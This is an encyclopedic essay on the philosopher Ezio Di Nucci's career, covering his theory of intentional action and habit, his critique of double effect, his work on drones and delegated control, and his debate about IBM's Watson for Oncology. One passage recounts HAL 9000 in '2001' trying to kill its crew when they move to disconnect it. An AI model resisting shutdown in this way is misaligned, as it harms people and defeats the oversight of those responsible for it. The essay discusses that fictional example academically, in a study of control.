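# Ezio Di Nucci: career and work, from the philosophy of action to the ethics of AI

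## Rome, Edinburgh, Dublin and Essen, to 2014: a theory of acting without thinking

Ezio Di Nucci is a philosopher from Rome who works on the theory of action and applied ethics, and is now professor of bioethics at the University of Copenhagen. In much of his writing he asks what it takes to be in control of something, first about human habits and later about machines and governments.

According to *Prof. Ezio Di Nucci*, a short biography from the Center for Ethics and Philosophy in Practice, he grew up in Rome, took his doctorate at the University of Edinburgh in 2008 and taught in Scotland, Ireland and Germany before moving to Denmark in 2015. His Scottish posts were at Edinburgh and Stirling. By May 2009 he was at University College Dublin, the address given in Di Nucci (2009), *On how to interpret the role of the future within the abortion debate*. IxTheo's library catalogue entry, *Di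 Nucci, Ezio*, lists him at the University of Duisburg-Essen from 2009 and dates his habilitation there to 2014. The habilitation is a qualification beyond the doctorate, usually based on a second book-length thesis, that scholars in German-speaking countries have traditionally needed to become full professors. At the end of 2014 he was still an assistant professor in Essen.

In 2006, before his doctorate, Di Nucci published his first book, *Content, Consciousness, and Perception*, a collection of essays in the philosophy of mind. He edited it and wrote its introduction with Conor McHugh, according to Philosophie.ch's *Ezio Di Nucci*.

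### What makes a movement an intentional action

The thesis, Di Nucci (2008), *Mind Out of Action*, begins with the sentence "We think less than we think." Bill Pollard, who had written on habit, and Matthew Nudds supervised it, and it came out as a book the same year. In it, Di Nucci asks what makes a movement an intentional action rather than something that happens to a person. He starts from automatic actions, which people do without deliberating about them or attending to them, such as turning on the radio in the morning, changing gear, ducking a blow or, in Keith Jarrett's case, improvising at the piano. Philosophers of action tend to start instead from someone who weighs up what to do and then does it.

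Intuitively, we act intentionally even when we do things like changing gear without thinking. Di Nucci concluded from a survey, reported in an appendix, that this intuition is widely shared. The survey supports only his starting point, because his opponents also count changing gear as intentional but disagree with him about why.

The dominant theory was, and remains, causalism, which holds that a movement is an intentional action because certain mental states of the agent cause it. Donald Davidson gave the classic version in 1963, and Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, explains it with the example of a woman flipping a light switch. She flips it intentionally only if a "primary reason" causes her to. A primary reason consists of a pro attitude (a desire, an urge, a principle, a goal) towards actions with some property, such as illuminating the room, and a belief that flipping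 the switch has that property. The belief must be about flipping the switch. If she believes only that "turning on the light" will illuminate the room, she has a reason for what she does under that description but not under the description "flipping the switch". Causes are events, whereas beliefs and desires are standing states, so Davidson held that the cause is the onset of a state, the moment when she forms the desire or notices that the room is dark.

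It is demanding to require both a belief and a desire every time somebody changes gear. Other causalists replaced this pair with a single state, the intention. The most basic theory of this sort is the Simple View, on which a person does something intentionally only if she intends to do it. Michael Bratman attacked this view in the 1980s with an example involving two video games.

A player who can use both hands equally well plays two games at once, one with each hand. In each he tries to steer a missile into a target. The games are linked: hitting either target ends both games, and if he is about to hit both at once, both shut down and he hits neither. He knows all this. Each target is hard to hit, so he goes for both, to improve his chances of hitting one. He hits target 1, by skill, in just the way he was trying to. Bratman's argument then runs:

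1. The player hits target 1 intentionally.
2. If the Simple View is true, he therefore intended to hit target 1.
3. His attitude to target 2 was exactly the same, so he also intended to hit target 2.
4. He knows that he cannot hit both, and it is irrational to hold two intentions that one believes one cannot carry out together.
5. But the player is not irrational. Going for both was a sensible strategy.
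6. So he did not have both intentions, and since nothing sets one apart from the other, he had neither. He hit target 1 intentionally without intending to hit target 1, and the Simple View is false.

Di Nucci accepts this, and in *Simply, false* (2009) he argued that five published objections to the example fail. He was less happy with Bratman's replacement for the Simple View, the Single Phenomenon View. As Mele (2021) states it, someone who does A intentionally must intend to do something, though not necessarily A. This seems to fit drivers, who intend to get to work and change gear intentionally on the way without intending each change. But driving to work also wears down the tyres, and nobody would say that a commuter does that intentionally. Bratman therefore needs a rule for which unintended things count as intentional, and he supplies it with the notion of an intention's "motivational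 potential". Di Nucci finds this notion mysterious and thinks that Bratman, by introducing it, acknowledges that the theory needs refining but doesn't refine it.

His main complaint is about evidence. A driver who changes gear while thinking about lunch is not aware of any desire or belief about the gear stick. The causalist has to say that the driver has these states unconsciously. According to the thesis, the only reason to think so is that the theory requires it. In *Automatic Actions* (2011), an article in the journal *Rationality, Markets and Morals*, Di Nucci considered two better grounds. The first is that we must attribute such states to make rational sense of what the driver does; he replied that we can often make sense of it without them. The second is that the driver, if asked, may well say that he wanted fourth gear. Di Nucci disputes this ground too. An answer to a later question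 is weak evidence about a state that is supposed to have caused an earlier movement.

This argument shifts the burden of proof but doesn't show that the states are absent. A causalist can reply that people believe many things they are not currently thinking about. Davidson's own version cannot easily use this reply, because it needs an event, the onset of a mental state at this junction, and a belief about gears that the driver has held for twenty years is not an event. Defenders of the Simple View can reply that thinking about something else does not obviously mean the driver lacks an intention to change gear.

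### Guidance

Di Nucci's alternative comes from Harry Frankfurt, who argued in 1978 that what matters is the relation between a person and her movement while it is going on, whatever came before it. Frankfurt's example is a driver who lets his car coast downhill because he is satisfied with its speed and direction. The car still moves under his guidance, because he is ready to intervene if necessary and able to do so more or less effectively. Bodily movements work the same way. The driver's hand moves to the gear stick without a thought, but if something blocked it he would adjust, and if a child ran into the road he would brake instead. He could not intervene in a muscle spasm like this.

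Guidance has to be a capacity, because if controlling a movement were a further action, defining action in terms of control would be circular. Di Nucci says that one can be in control of something without actively controlling it, an idea he later applied to robots and drones.

On the guidance view, a person does something intentionally if and only if it is under that person's guidance. Frankfurt thought that guidance is enough to make a movement an action but not to make it an intentional action, because he treated "acting intentionally" and "acting with an intention" as the same thing. Di Nucci distinguishes the two, and holds that the absent-minded driver changes into fourth gear intentionally without having any intention about it.

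"If and only if" is also stronger than what Davidson claimed. He gave only necessary conditions, because he saw that the right mental states can cause a movement in the wrong way. In his example, a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope and knows that letting go would do it, and this thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. His belief and desire cause the movement and make sense of it, but he does not let go intentionally. Philosophers have spent decades trying to repair causalism to deal with such deviant causal chains. In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci says that these cases trouble us because the climber has lost control, and that if control is a separate condition of action, we cannot tell whether a movement is an action from its causes alone. He adds that this is a little quick. Our intuitions may contain a control condition without the theory having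 to contain one, and a causalist may hope to explain control in terms of mental states, for instance by requiring that the agent's plan guide the movement as it unfolds.

Di Nucci accepts that people have intentions, desires and beliefs, that these matter to what they do, and that they may even play some causal role. But he denies that mental states with a specific content, acting as causes, are necessary and sufficient for intentional action.

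In 2011 Di Nucci drew a consequence for free will from the guidance view. Frankfurt famously argued that a person can be morally responsible for something even though he could not have done otherwise. In his example, Jones kills Smith for reasons of his own. Unknown to Jones, Black was ready to manipulate his brain and make him kill Smith if he had been about to decide against it. Jones would have killed Smith either way, yet he is plainly responsible. In *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*, Di Nucci replies that if Black had stepped in, Jones would not have guided his own movements and so, on Frankfurt's own account of action, would not have killed anybody. He would have been Black's instrument, as a baton is a policeman's. Jones could therefore have avoided killing Smith, and the example fails.

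The argument depends on how much Black does. Di Nucci himself notes that Black might only nudge Jones's decision and leave the rest to him, like a passenger who grabs the wheel for a second at the motorway exit. In that case Jones guides the killing, though not the choice, and it is much harder to show that Frankfurt is inconsistent.

### Mindlessness

The thesis offered a full theory of intentional action. In *Mindlessness*, the book that followed five years later, Di Nucci (2013) announces no new theory and mainly wants to show that acting without thinking is normal, intentional and rational. He adds a large body of psychology, an argument that thinking can do harm, and a defence of free will.

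The psychologist Sian Beilock and her colleagues found that expert golfers did better under time pressure than without it, while novices did worse. In a related study, experts did worse when they had to concentrate on their swing than when they had to count tones from a recorder, while novices did better. Di Nucci infers that whether thinking helps depends on a person's history and training, not on what is in her mind at the time. He makes a similar point with the psychologist Gary Klein's story of a fire chief who got his crew out of a burning building just before the floor collapsed. The chief realised only afterwards that the fire had been strangely quiet and his ears strangely hot, and they might all have died if he had stopped to work out what was wrong.

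These findings are relevant to when thinking helps, but less relevant to causalism, because a golfer who is counting tones still wants to hit the ball well. Some of the book's other evidence comes from priming experiments, in which unnoticed cues influence what people do. Several of the best-known of these experiments have since failed to replicate, though the examples of the golfers and the morning routines don't depend on them.

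The book's best example, which Di Nucci owes to a student, is an old man who takes his umbrella every day, whatever the weather. Di Nucci argues that the habit is rational because we should judge it as a policy and not by a single day. On a mild day, taking the umbrella wastes a little energy and looks like a mistake that conscious thought should have corrected. But the man never has to watch a forecast, which might be wrong anyway.

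Di Nucci thinks philosophers underrate mindlessness, but in the last part of the book he turns to some psychologists who, in his view, overrate it by treating automatic behaviour as a threat to free will. He argues that we are no less free when we act without thinking than when we think first. Weichold (2016) reviewed the book favourably in *Ezio Di Nucci: Mindlessness*, saying it shows how much analytic philosophy of action can gain from experiments on unreflective behaviour.

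One of Di Nucci's examples is a problem for the guidance view. You are driving your partner to the airport. Part of the route is also your way to work, and at the usual junction you turn off towards the office. She misses her flight. Di Nucci lists several possible responses: the turn was a full-blown action and you have no excuse; the habit overpowered you and she should show some understanding; or you are responsible for the habit as a whole, which serves you well on most days. You were awake, your hands were on the wheel, and you could have corrected the turn at any moment, so it was under your guidance. If guidance is sufficient for intentional action, you turned towards the office intentionally, but most people would not describe a slip that way.

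Felletti (2023), in the Duisburg-Essen doctoral dissertation *Habitual Actions and Intentionality*, rejects this part of the theory. Neil Roughley supervised the dissertation, and Di Nucci, who had organised two meetings on automatic action with Roughley in 2012 and 2013, was one of its two examiners. Felletti agrees with Di Nucci that we control habitual actions and that intentions do not cause them. She argues for the second claim from what such actions feel like, from slips, and from habits that conflict with what a person wants. But she concludes that habitual actions are non-intentional, so they are no objection to causalism as a theory of intentional action. Her view is close to Frankfurt's, on which guidance is enough for action but intentional action requires something more.

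Lumer (2017), also a causalist, concedes less. *Automatic Actions* examines psychological mechanisms behind automatic behaviour, including plans made in advance ("when I see a letterbox, I'll post this"), four kinds of habit, and the unconscious mimicry of other people. Lumer argues that all but one of them produce actions that are intentional by the causalist test, since an intention formed a week before the movement may be enough. The exception is the naturally acquired habit, though he argues that we can be responsible even for what we do from such habits. He thinks this answers the challenge, and it does answer a good part of it. But many of the routines in Di Nucci's examples (the radio, the kettle, the turn towards the office) look like habits that nobody decided to acquire, and Lumer himself accepts that behaviour of this kind fails the causalist test.

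### Medical ethics, and an attack on double effect

During these years Di Nucci also wrote about medicine. In 2009, a year after his doctorate, he joined a dispute in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* over Don Marquis's argument against abortion. Marquis holds that killing an adult is wrong because it deprives the victim of a valuable future, and that abortion deprives a foetus of a future like ours. Carson Strong had objected that it is seriously wrong to kill some people who have no valuable future to lose, such as terminally ill patients. Di Nucci (2009), in *Abortion: Strong's counterexamples fail*, considered three meanings of "valuable future". If it means a future like ours, the examples are irrelevant to Marquis's argument. If it means a future that the patient wants, either the patients do have one or killing them is not seriously wrong. If an objective standard decides which futures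 are valuable, unpalatable moral claims follow. Strong (2009), in *Reply to Di Nucci*, answered in the same issue that Marquis uses "valuable future" and "future like ours" interchangeably, and that the objection therefore fails. Di Nucci responded from Dublin within weeks.

The doctrine of double effect connects Di Nucci's interests in action theory and ethics. As McMahan (2009) formulates the doctrine in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, it can be permissible to bring about bad effects, even the deaths of innocent people, provided that one does not intend them. The usual illustration compares two pilots. Terror Bomber bombs a school in order to kill the children and terrorise the enemy's population. Strategic Bomber bombs a munitions plant, knowing that the explosion will also destroy the school next door and kill the same children. Defenders of the doctrine say that Strategic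 Bomber may go ahead if the military gain is great enough, but that Terror Bomber may not, because he intends the deaths as a means.

Di Nucci had already connected double effect with his work on habit in *Mindlessness*. He argued that philosophers overrate thought both when they make it necessary for explaining an action and when they make it necessary for justifying one, and he regards double effect as the clearest case of the second mistake. The guidance view connects the two topics more closely. Both pilots could turn back at any point before they release the bombs, so on this view both would seem to kill the children intentionally, though only one of them intends to.

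*Ethics Without Intention* (2014), which was also Di Nucci's habilitation thesis, is a book-length case for abandoning the doctrine of double effect. Tully (2015) reviews it chapter by chapter. The argument about the bombers supposes that both know they cannot destroy the munitions without killing the children, or kill the children without destroying the munitions. Since they drop the same bombs to weaken the same enemy and foresee the same results, it is unclear where a difference in intention could come from. If Terror Bomber violates a pilot's duty to aim at the munitions, then that duty explains the moral difference and the doctrine is not needed. *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, a separate article, similarly argues that if the two men believe the same things about what will cause what, Terror Bomber's decision to go after children is gratuitous, and that this may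 be why we condemn him.

Another chapter deals with a problem Philippa Foot noticed in the 1960s. A party of cavers is trapped by rising water because one of them is stuck in the exit, and they have dynamite. If they can say that they intend only to blast him out of the hole and merely foresee that he will die, almost any killing can pass as a side effect. Di Nucci examines ten attempts to explain why they can't say this, and rejects them all.

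He also argues that the doctrine is useless to anyone who has to decide what to do. A pilot who learns that he may drop the bombs only with the right intention can change his intention and fly the same mission. If nobody can change intentions at will, then what the pilot is permitted to do depends on something he cannot control. Tully finds this last step vague and rushed.

The book also has survey evidence. In the standard trolley problem, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five people to one, and most respondents say that he may. Di Nucci first gave people Judith Jarvis Thomson's version, in which the bystander has a third option of sending the trolley towards himself. When these respondents then considered the standard case, only a little over a third thought it permissible to divert the trolley to the stranger. This striking result suggests that philosophers should put less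 weight on what people say about the standard case. Di Nucci also thinks that turning the trolley is wrong, because a bystander who is not obliged to sacrifice himself may not sacrifice a stranger instead. He thinks this counts against the doctrine of double effect, which he takes to permit turning the trolley. Tully objects that the doctrine is not committed to that verdict just because some people use it to defend turning the trolley.

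More generally, Tully objects that Di Nucci neglects the traditional doctrine's requirement of proportion between the good and the harm when he argues that the doctrine frees people from responsibility for every harm they foresee but do not intend. Philosophers have continued to defend the doctrine. In *Intention and Wrongdoing*, Stuchlik answers its critics by grounding it in an ideal of human solidarity.

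The chapter closest to medicine compares embryos lost in natural conception with embryos lost in IVF. Di Nucci argues that double effect implies a moral difference between the two where there is none. He also suggests that a researcher who takes embryos apart for their stem cells may not intend their deaths, since she would not "go after them" if they somehow survived. Tully thinks this is the least developed argument in the book, and points out that Di Nucci replied "Yeah right!" when others said that the bombers of cities had meant to destroy only houses and not the people asleep in them.

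## Robots and military drones, 2014 to 2017: control without controlling

Di Nucci extended his account of habit to machines in *Who's Afraid of Robots?*, a paper he wrote with Filippo Santoni de Sio, who works on the ethics of technology, for a Munich workshop on robots in film in February 2014. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio (2014) argue that we need not fear robots merely because we do not steer them directly and consciously. For their claims about human action, they cite *Mind Out of Action*, *Mindlessness* and four of Di Nucci's articles.

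They start from HAL 9000, the ship's computer in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey*. At first HAL is an ideal colleague that works faster than the crew, makes no mistakes and is pleasant to talk to. Then it malfunctions, and when the crew decide to disconnect it, it tries to kill them and carry on with the mission alone. The authors find the same mixed feelings about delegation in the debate on war robots, where some people expect robots to reduce deaths among soldiers and civilians and others recoil from letting a machine do the killing.

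### From the tennis racket to the office lights

Someone learning tennis has to look at the racket. With practice she stops looking and hits the ball better than before, so her control over the stroke grows while she does less controlling. She has delegated part of the task to mechanisms in her own body, which frees her attention for other things. But Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio think it matters more that she can stop looking because she has become good at the game.

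This sounds like a paradox only if control is something that people do (Di Nucci later wrote a book about a related paradox). The paper treats control as a capacity and controlling as an activity, and holds that a person can have either without the other. A security guard who watches the entrance of a bank all night while thieves get in from underneath is controlling without having control. Likewise, someone who can't play tennis may stare hard at the incoming ball and still not control his shot. Conversely, a person walking down the street controls her steps without doing anything extra to control them. The paper contrasts her with the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's mountaineer, who thinks about each step as he crosses icy rocks in the dark and a high wind. The guidance view treats the driver who lets his car coast like the walker, as having control without controlling.

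The next example is a university corridor where the lights go on automatically when someone walks in. The members of the department have outsourced the controlling, since they no longer flip a switch, but they have not lost control of the lights. They may even have gained control over how much electricity they use, because the system makes up for people who are too lazy or forgetful to turn them off. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio distinguish a strong claim, that outsourcing the controlling may increase control, from a weak one, that it need not reduce control. They say the weak claim is enough to answer people who fear technology because they expect to lose control.

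The tennis player has herself become better at tennis, whereas nobody in the department has become better at anything. This difference matters for the rest of the argument, because the staff benefit from the sensor's reliability only as long as they can make the lighting do what they want. The authors recognise how important this condition is, and say that delegation is harmless provided that we keep overall control of the system we delegate to. They add in a footnote that people may also delegate for worse reasons than reliability, such as commercial pressure to buy automatic lighting.

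### What overall control requires

Whether the staff have control over the lights depends on whether they belong to a decision-making process that could reverse the change. If they voted for automatic lighting in a department meeting and could vote against it at the next one, they have control, even without an off switch. If administrators imposed the lighting and the staff have no say, they don't have control, even if they like it. The authors imagine a visitor who objects to the system on reasonable grounds, and the staff who voted for it cannot answer that they have no control over it.

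A political leader who approves the use of autonomous drones that nobody can shut down no longer controls them. She may still be responsible for what they do, because she controlled the decision to approve them and could reasonably have expected this result. The paper leaves open exactly when control requires a shut-down button, and suggests that the answer varies with the social and technological context. It presumably depends largely on how much time there is to intervene and how much harm is possible. A department can put up with bad lighting until its next meeting, whereas an air strike is over before anyone could meet to stop it. HAL's crew had a further problem, because although they could disconnect the computer, it fought back when they tried.

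An obvious objection is that a drone is not much like an arm, because we know our own bodies in a way that we don't know machines, and our bodies don't fail the way a drone does when it short-circuits and flies off. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio reply first that the line between body and device is hard to draw, citing Neil Harbisson, an artist with an antenna in his skull that lets him hear colours. They add that bodies malfunction too, perhaps less predictably than machines, since nobody designed them. And people are often ignorant of their own minds, as with Freudian slips, or the priming experiments in which people who had read words associated with old age walked more slowly without noticing. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio knew of the failed replications, so they say only what would follow if the results were sound.

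These replies show that people do not have perfect knowledge or control of their own bodies, but they are weaker evidence that the remaining differences are unimportant. Harbisson's antenna serves Harbisson, but a drone depends on a manufacturer, programmers, operators and a chain of command, whose aims may differ. A faulty program also affects every machine that runs it, whereas a bad habit belongs to one person.

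### Kenneth Parks and the two risks

Because office lights may seem too simple to tell us anything about robots, the paper also discusses a complicated human case in which delegation ended terribly, described more fully in a separate article by the same authors. Early on 23 May 1987 Kenneth Parks, a Canadian, got up from the couch where he had fallen asleep, drove 23 kilometres to his parents-in-law's house, strangled his father-in-law until he lost consciousness and stabbed his mother-in-law to death. He then drove to a police station and said, in great confusion, that he thought he had killed someone. He had been sleepwalking, and a court acquitted him.

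In the 2014 chapter Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio name two risks that make direct, conscious control preferable to delegation:

- We have reason to think that the "scripts" behind our less than fully conscious behaviour conflict with our general goals.
- We have reason to fear that, while we are not in conscious control, somebody else will take over our behaviour and direct it against our interests.

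The driver who turns off towards his office when his partner has a flight to catch is a mild case of the first risk, and Parks is an extreme one. Parks drove competently through at least four sets of traffic lights, but while sleepwalking he could not weigh any reason against what he was doing. The philosopher Neil Levy has suggested that sleepwalkers become violent when something interrupts a well-learned routine and they take the interruption for a threat. Similarly, a robot that performs its routine reliably might do something dreadful in a situation outside that routine. The second risk is familiar from machines, since an enemy who hacks a drone can turn it on the people who launched it. The paper applies both conditions to war robots "with due caution".

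Parks also raises the question of who is responsible for what happens when nobody is consciously in control. Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci (2017), in *Pushing the Margins of Responsibility*, agree with the acquittal but reject the usual legal reason for it, which is that a sleepwalker's movements are involuntary, like a reflex or an epileptic fit. Parks pursued a goal, coordinated his movements, responded to his surroundings and used skills and knowledge that were his own, such as the way to the house. The authors conclude that at least some of what he did was genuine action. (If so, he seems to have guided the car much as any commuter does, which is awkward for the guidance view, because few people would say that he went there intentionally.)

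They call his responsibility "marginal". They say a person deserves ordinary blame only if he is a full member of the moral community when he acts, he acts voluntarily, and his action causes the harm in the right way. Parks meets the causal condition in full and the other two only in part, so strangers are not entitled to condemn him. But his wife, whose mother he had killed, was entitled to some resentment, and he owed her more than sorrow over an unlucky event.

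This depends on Parks having been a competent adult before and after that night, able to understand what he had done. Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci contrast him with small children, vicious dogs and intelligent machines. We may disapprove of what these do, but we can't hold them responsible, because they can't answer for it. So if a robot does harm, either a human is responsible or nobody is.

### Copenhagen, and a book about drones

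Di Nucci moved from Essen to the University of Copenhagen in 2015 as associate professor of medical ethics. In 2016 he and Santoni de Sio published *Drones and Responsibility*, a collection on who is responsible for what a weapon does. It grew out of a conference in Delft in spring 2014 and has four parts.

In the part on law, the contributors ask how drones complicate the prosecution of individuals for war crimes, and what would have to change in international criminal law and military practice to avoid "responsibility gaps", where a wrong occurs and it is hard to hold anyone responsible. In the part on states, they ask when a state may use drones, when it must not, and whether it is ever obliged to, given its duties to its own citizens and to the people it might target. The part on design covers how people and drones work together, and the last part covers how drones change our ideas of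 agency and moral responsibility.

The editors, Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio, chose contributors with differing views. Vincent Müller's chapter is titled "Autonomous killer robots are probably good news". In her chapter on targeted killings, Chantal Meloni examines the court cases that followed the American killing of Al-Aulaqi and the Israeli killing of Salah Shehadeh, and shows how hard it is to establish legal responsibility for such killings in domestic courts.

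The introduction to *Drones and Responsibility* discusses the philosopher Robert Sparrow's argument that a commanding officer cannot be responsible for everything an autonomous weapon does, because the officer's orders do not determine its actions. The example of the leader without a shut-down button suggests one answer to Sparrow, that a person can be responsible for what she no longer controls if she knowingly set it going. This answer works only if she could reasonably have expected the outcome, and that may be in doubt with an autonomous weapon. The introduction also describes a different approach, value-sensitive design, which focuses less on blaming engineers afterwards than on what they ought to do beforehand.

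In August 2016, the week the book came out, Di Nucci presented his own view to a wider public in *Are drones out of control?*, a guest post for the website GAEI. He thinks people fear drones because they misunderstand control. In the 2014 chapter, he and Santoni de Sio had not needed to choose between the strong and the weak claim, but here he commits to a version of the strong one, that delegating control normally increases it, whether the delegate is a person or a system. His example is his bicycle lock, which protects the bicycle better than he could and lets him get on with his work.

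He also compares delegation with what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls choosing not to choose. People often let an expert choose for them, which is itself a choice. Di Nucci says that delegating control is a form of control in the same way. The comparison doesn't establish this, because a person can also choose to give up control, as when he gives away his car. Whether someone who delegates a task still controls it depends on whether he can take it back, as Di Nucci can with his bicycle because he has the key.

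In the post, Di Nucci cites the Obama administration's own figures for American strikes by drones and manned aircraft from 2009 to 2015, which put the dead at between 2,372 and 2,581 enemy combatants and between 64 and 116 civilians. Other estimates of civilian deaths go up to 800. He thinks many of these people would still be alive if the United States had had no armed drones, because drones make targeted killing politically acceptable. He does not defend the strikes, but in his view this problem has nothing to do with philosophical issues about control.

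### Do drones make war more likely?

He developed the political point in an article for the Danish journal *Politik*. Di Nucci (2017), in *Drones and the Threshold for Waging War*, discusses an argument by Zack Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu, who think it could be a good thing if drones made it easier to go to war. Governments are reluctant to risk their soldiers' lives for foreigners. Beauchamp and Savulescu cite the Clinton administration's decision to stay out of Rwanda, and Kosovo, where they think that fear of casualties made the intervention less effective. With drones there might be more humanitarian interventions, and better ones. Di Nucci finds four claims in this:

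1. Drones reduce the casualties of the side that uses them.
2. Drones make war more likely.
3. Drones make war more likely *because* they reduce that side's casualties.
4. This is not necessarily bad, since humanitarian interventions are wars too.

In a preprint of the article, Di Nucci says he has "no qualms" about the claim that a lower threshold is not necessarily bad. But he would rather know whether it is good overall, counting the other wars that drones would make possible.

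Di Nucci finds it plausible that drones reduce casualties among soldiers. But a country's casualties include its civilians, and an enemy who can no longer reach soldiers may attack civilians instead, at home or among the contractors and aid workers in the war zone. Drone operators can fly deadly missions during working hours and go home to their families in the evening, so Di Nucci asks whether an enemy might attack an operator on her way to work and count the bystanders as collateral damage. If operators are instead legitimate targets only while on duty, drones give a country's fighters moral as well as physical protection, since an enemy may legitimately attack ordinary soldiers even when they are resting at their base.

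Di Nucci mainly disputes the causal claim that drones make war more likely because they save the lives of one's own soldiers. As evidence, he cites a May 2013 speech in which Barack Obama warned that manned operations would make the United States look like an occupying army and might set off an international crisis. Di Nucci thinks Obama was talking mainly about what other countries would accept, apart from any saving of American lives. He adds that drone operations are harder for the media to report on and escape some of the laws and procedures that apply to other operations. Drones could therefore make war easier even if they saved nobody on the side that uses them.

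One speech is not enough to establish what motivates governments, and in this one Obama also warned that sending in troops would mean more American deaths. Di Nucci himself notes that Obama's public reasons may not have been his real ones. A president may also care about both casualties and diplomacy, and the cases of Rwanda and Kosovo suggest that casualties matter. The article gives good reason to doubt that saving soldiers is the whole explanation, but saving soldiers may still be part of it.

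Di Nucci then describes the worst outcome, in which both sides lose. Drones might make war easier and also raise the casualties of the country that uses them, by provoking terrorism against its civilians. Voters might put up with this because they are less likely to see their government's policy as the cause of a terrorist attack than of a soldier's death. He acknowledges that he has offered no evidence that this is happening, and claims only that the arguments he has examined do not rule it out. That is a weak conclusion, though it counts against philosophers who assume that drones benefit everyone.

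The article is also in tension with his remark that the trouble with drones has nothing to do with control. In the lights example, the staff had control because they had a say in a decision they could reverse. If drone operations receive less press coverage and legal scrutiny than other operations, citizens and parliaments have less say in them. By the standard of the 2014 chapter, they have then lost some control over their country's wars, even if the air force controls its drones perfectly.

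### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio continued to work on the problem under the name "meaningful human control". According to *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024), the British organisation Article 36 brought the phrase to prominence from 2013 in the debate on autonomous weapons. Supporters of meaningful human control hold that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts her, without understanding the situation, does not have control in any sense that matters. Her position is much like that of the guard at the bank.

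In 2018 Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave a philosophical account of the idea, with two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands both the system and her own responsibility for it. Neither condition requires anybody to steer the machine or watch it constantly. The first condition goes further than a shut-down button or a vote, because it also addresses the danger that a machine's routines conflict with our goals.

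Abbink and colleagues, including Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, warn against overrating human control, since a self-driving car, for instance, cannot be drunk. Di Nucci wrote a chapter for the same handbook on whether there can be too much control.

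## Medical AI in Copenhagen, 2018 to 2020: the case of Watson for Oncology

Di Nucci taught ethics to future doctors in Copenhagen, and his lectures led to *Ethics in Healthcare* (2018), which introduces ethical theory and practice to students and professionals in fields such as medicine, nursing and dentistry. The Danish edition is called *Ethics4Medics*. A general practitioner who chaired the Norwegian Medical Association's ethics council reviewed it under the heading *Mest for filosofer* ("Mostly for philosophers"). Also in 2018, Di Nucci and Stefan Storrie edited *1984 and Philosophy*, a collection on George Orwell's novel. PhilPeople lists a chapter by him in it, "Physical jerks ungood", named after the compulsory morning exercises in the novel.

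In September 2019 he gave his inaugural lecture as professor with special responsibilities in bioethics, which the university newspaper announced in *Inaugural lecture by Ezio Di Nucci*. He led BioethicsCPH, a group of philosophers in the Department of Public Health who teach medical students the ethics and philosophy of medicine, and health informatics students those of technology. He also directed the Centre for Medical Science and Technology Studies, where philosophers work with anthropologists, sociologists and historians. According to the University of Copenhagen, Mette Nordahl Svendsen directed the centre until 2017. Di Nucci was one of her successors.

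In these years Di Nucci wrote more about IBM's Watson for Oncology than about any other medical technology. Rigshospitalet, Denmark's leading hospital, had tried it out in 2017.

### A ranked list and the patient's values

Watson for Oncology recommended treatments for cancer patients. It took details from the patient's record, such as age, type and stage of cancer, test results and other illnesses, which the doctor could check and add to. It drew on more than 300 medical journals and 200 textbooks, and on training by oncologists at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The doctor then saw a list of treatments marked green for recommended, amber for worth considering or red for not recommended. She could open the studies behind each treatment and read about its side effects. Watson ranked the treatments by "disease-free survival", roughly how long patients live after treatment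 without signs of the cancer.

Rosalind McDougall, a bioethicist at the University of Melbourne, thought this ranking raised a moral problem. In *Computer knows best?* (2019), she points out that one patient with a terminal illness may want more chemotherapy while another prefers palliative care. The best treatment therefore depends partly on what the patient values, but Watson applied the same criterion to everybody. (She describes the criterion as maximising lifespan, which is not quite the same thing, since a treatment can delay a relapse without making patients live longer.) The list also didn't show that it relied on a value judgement, so doctors and patients might assume the top entry was the correct answer.

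McDougall argues that patients' values should shape the ranking from the start, rather than come in only when patients react to it. This is her answer to the objection that patients can still discuss the list with their doctor. Value-sensitive design usually builds in values that a community shares, but patients in the same clinic have different values, so she proposes "value-flexible" design. A system that adapted to each patient's goals might even improve on ordinary practice, since few clinicians consistently try to involve patients in decisions.

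Di Nucci replied in the same journal with *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* (2019), in which he makes three objections.

Di Nucci's first objection is that McDougall confuses AI with machine learning. In his usage, AI imitates what humans do, whereas machine learning performs computations that humans lack the time or capacity for. Watson does the latter, and he thinks that calling it AI makes it sound more threatening than it is. This is his weakest objection, because computer scientists generally count machine learning as a branch of AI, and McDougall's argument is about how a program orders a list, whatever the program is called. Di Nucci soon dropped the distinction himself, in a chapter that describes Watson as "medical AI".

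Di Nucci also objects that McDougall underestimates personalised medicine. He says that a system like Watson, with its computing power, is better placed than an overworked oncologist to take account of each patient's wishes. This is a claim about what such systems could do, so it doesn't contradict McDougall's description of how Watson worked. She had also proposed building systems that take account of patients' wishes, so the two largely agree on this point.

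His third and most important objection comes from the philosophy of action and concerns what we delegate to Watson. If we delegate only the task of advising, the doctor and patient still make the decision, and the patient's autonomy is safe. He adds that human doctors have always been able to sway patients by how they present the options, so it is odd to start worrying about this only when a machine does it.

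The distinction between advice and decision still matters, because it affects who has to answer for the treatment. But it doesn't remove McDougall's worry, because ranking treatments takes a value judgment as well as evidence. If studies show that one drug delays relapse by three months but causes more vomiting than another, anyone who ranks the two has to judge whether the delay is worth the vomiting, which the studies can't settle.

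Di Nucci concludes, to his own surprise, that including the patient's point of view in Watson's calculations might make its advice opaque and no longer purely medical. This fits badly with his second objection, where he praised Watson for being able to include it. In an interview that September, DataEthics.eu's *Bioethics Professor* (2019), he said yes when asked whether Watson should then give only medical advice and leave out the patient's values. But no ranking of treatments can be purely medical, for the reason McDougall gave. A program could list treatments without ranking them, or show how the ranking changes with the patient's priorities, which would be value-flexible design.

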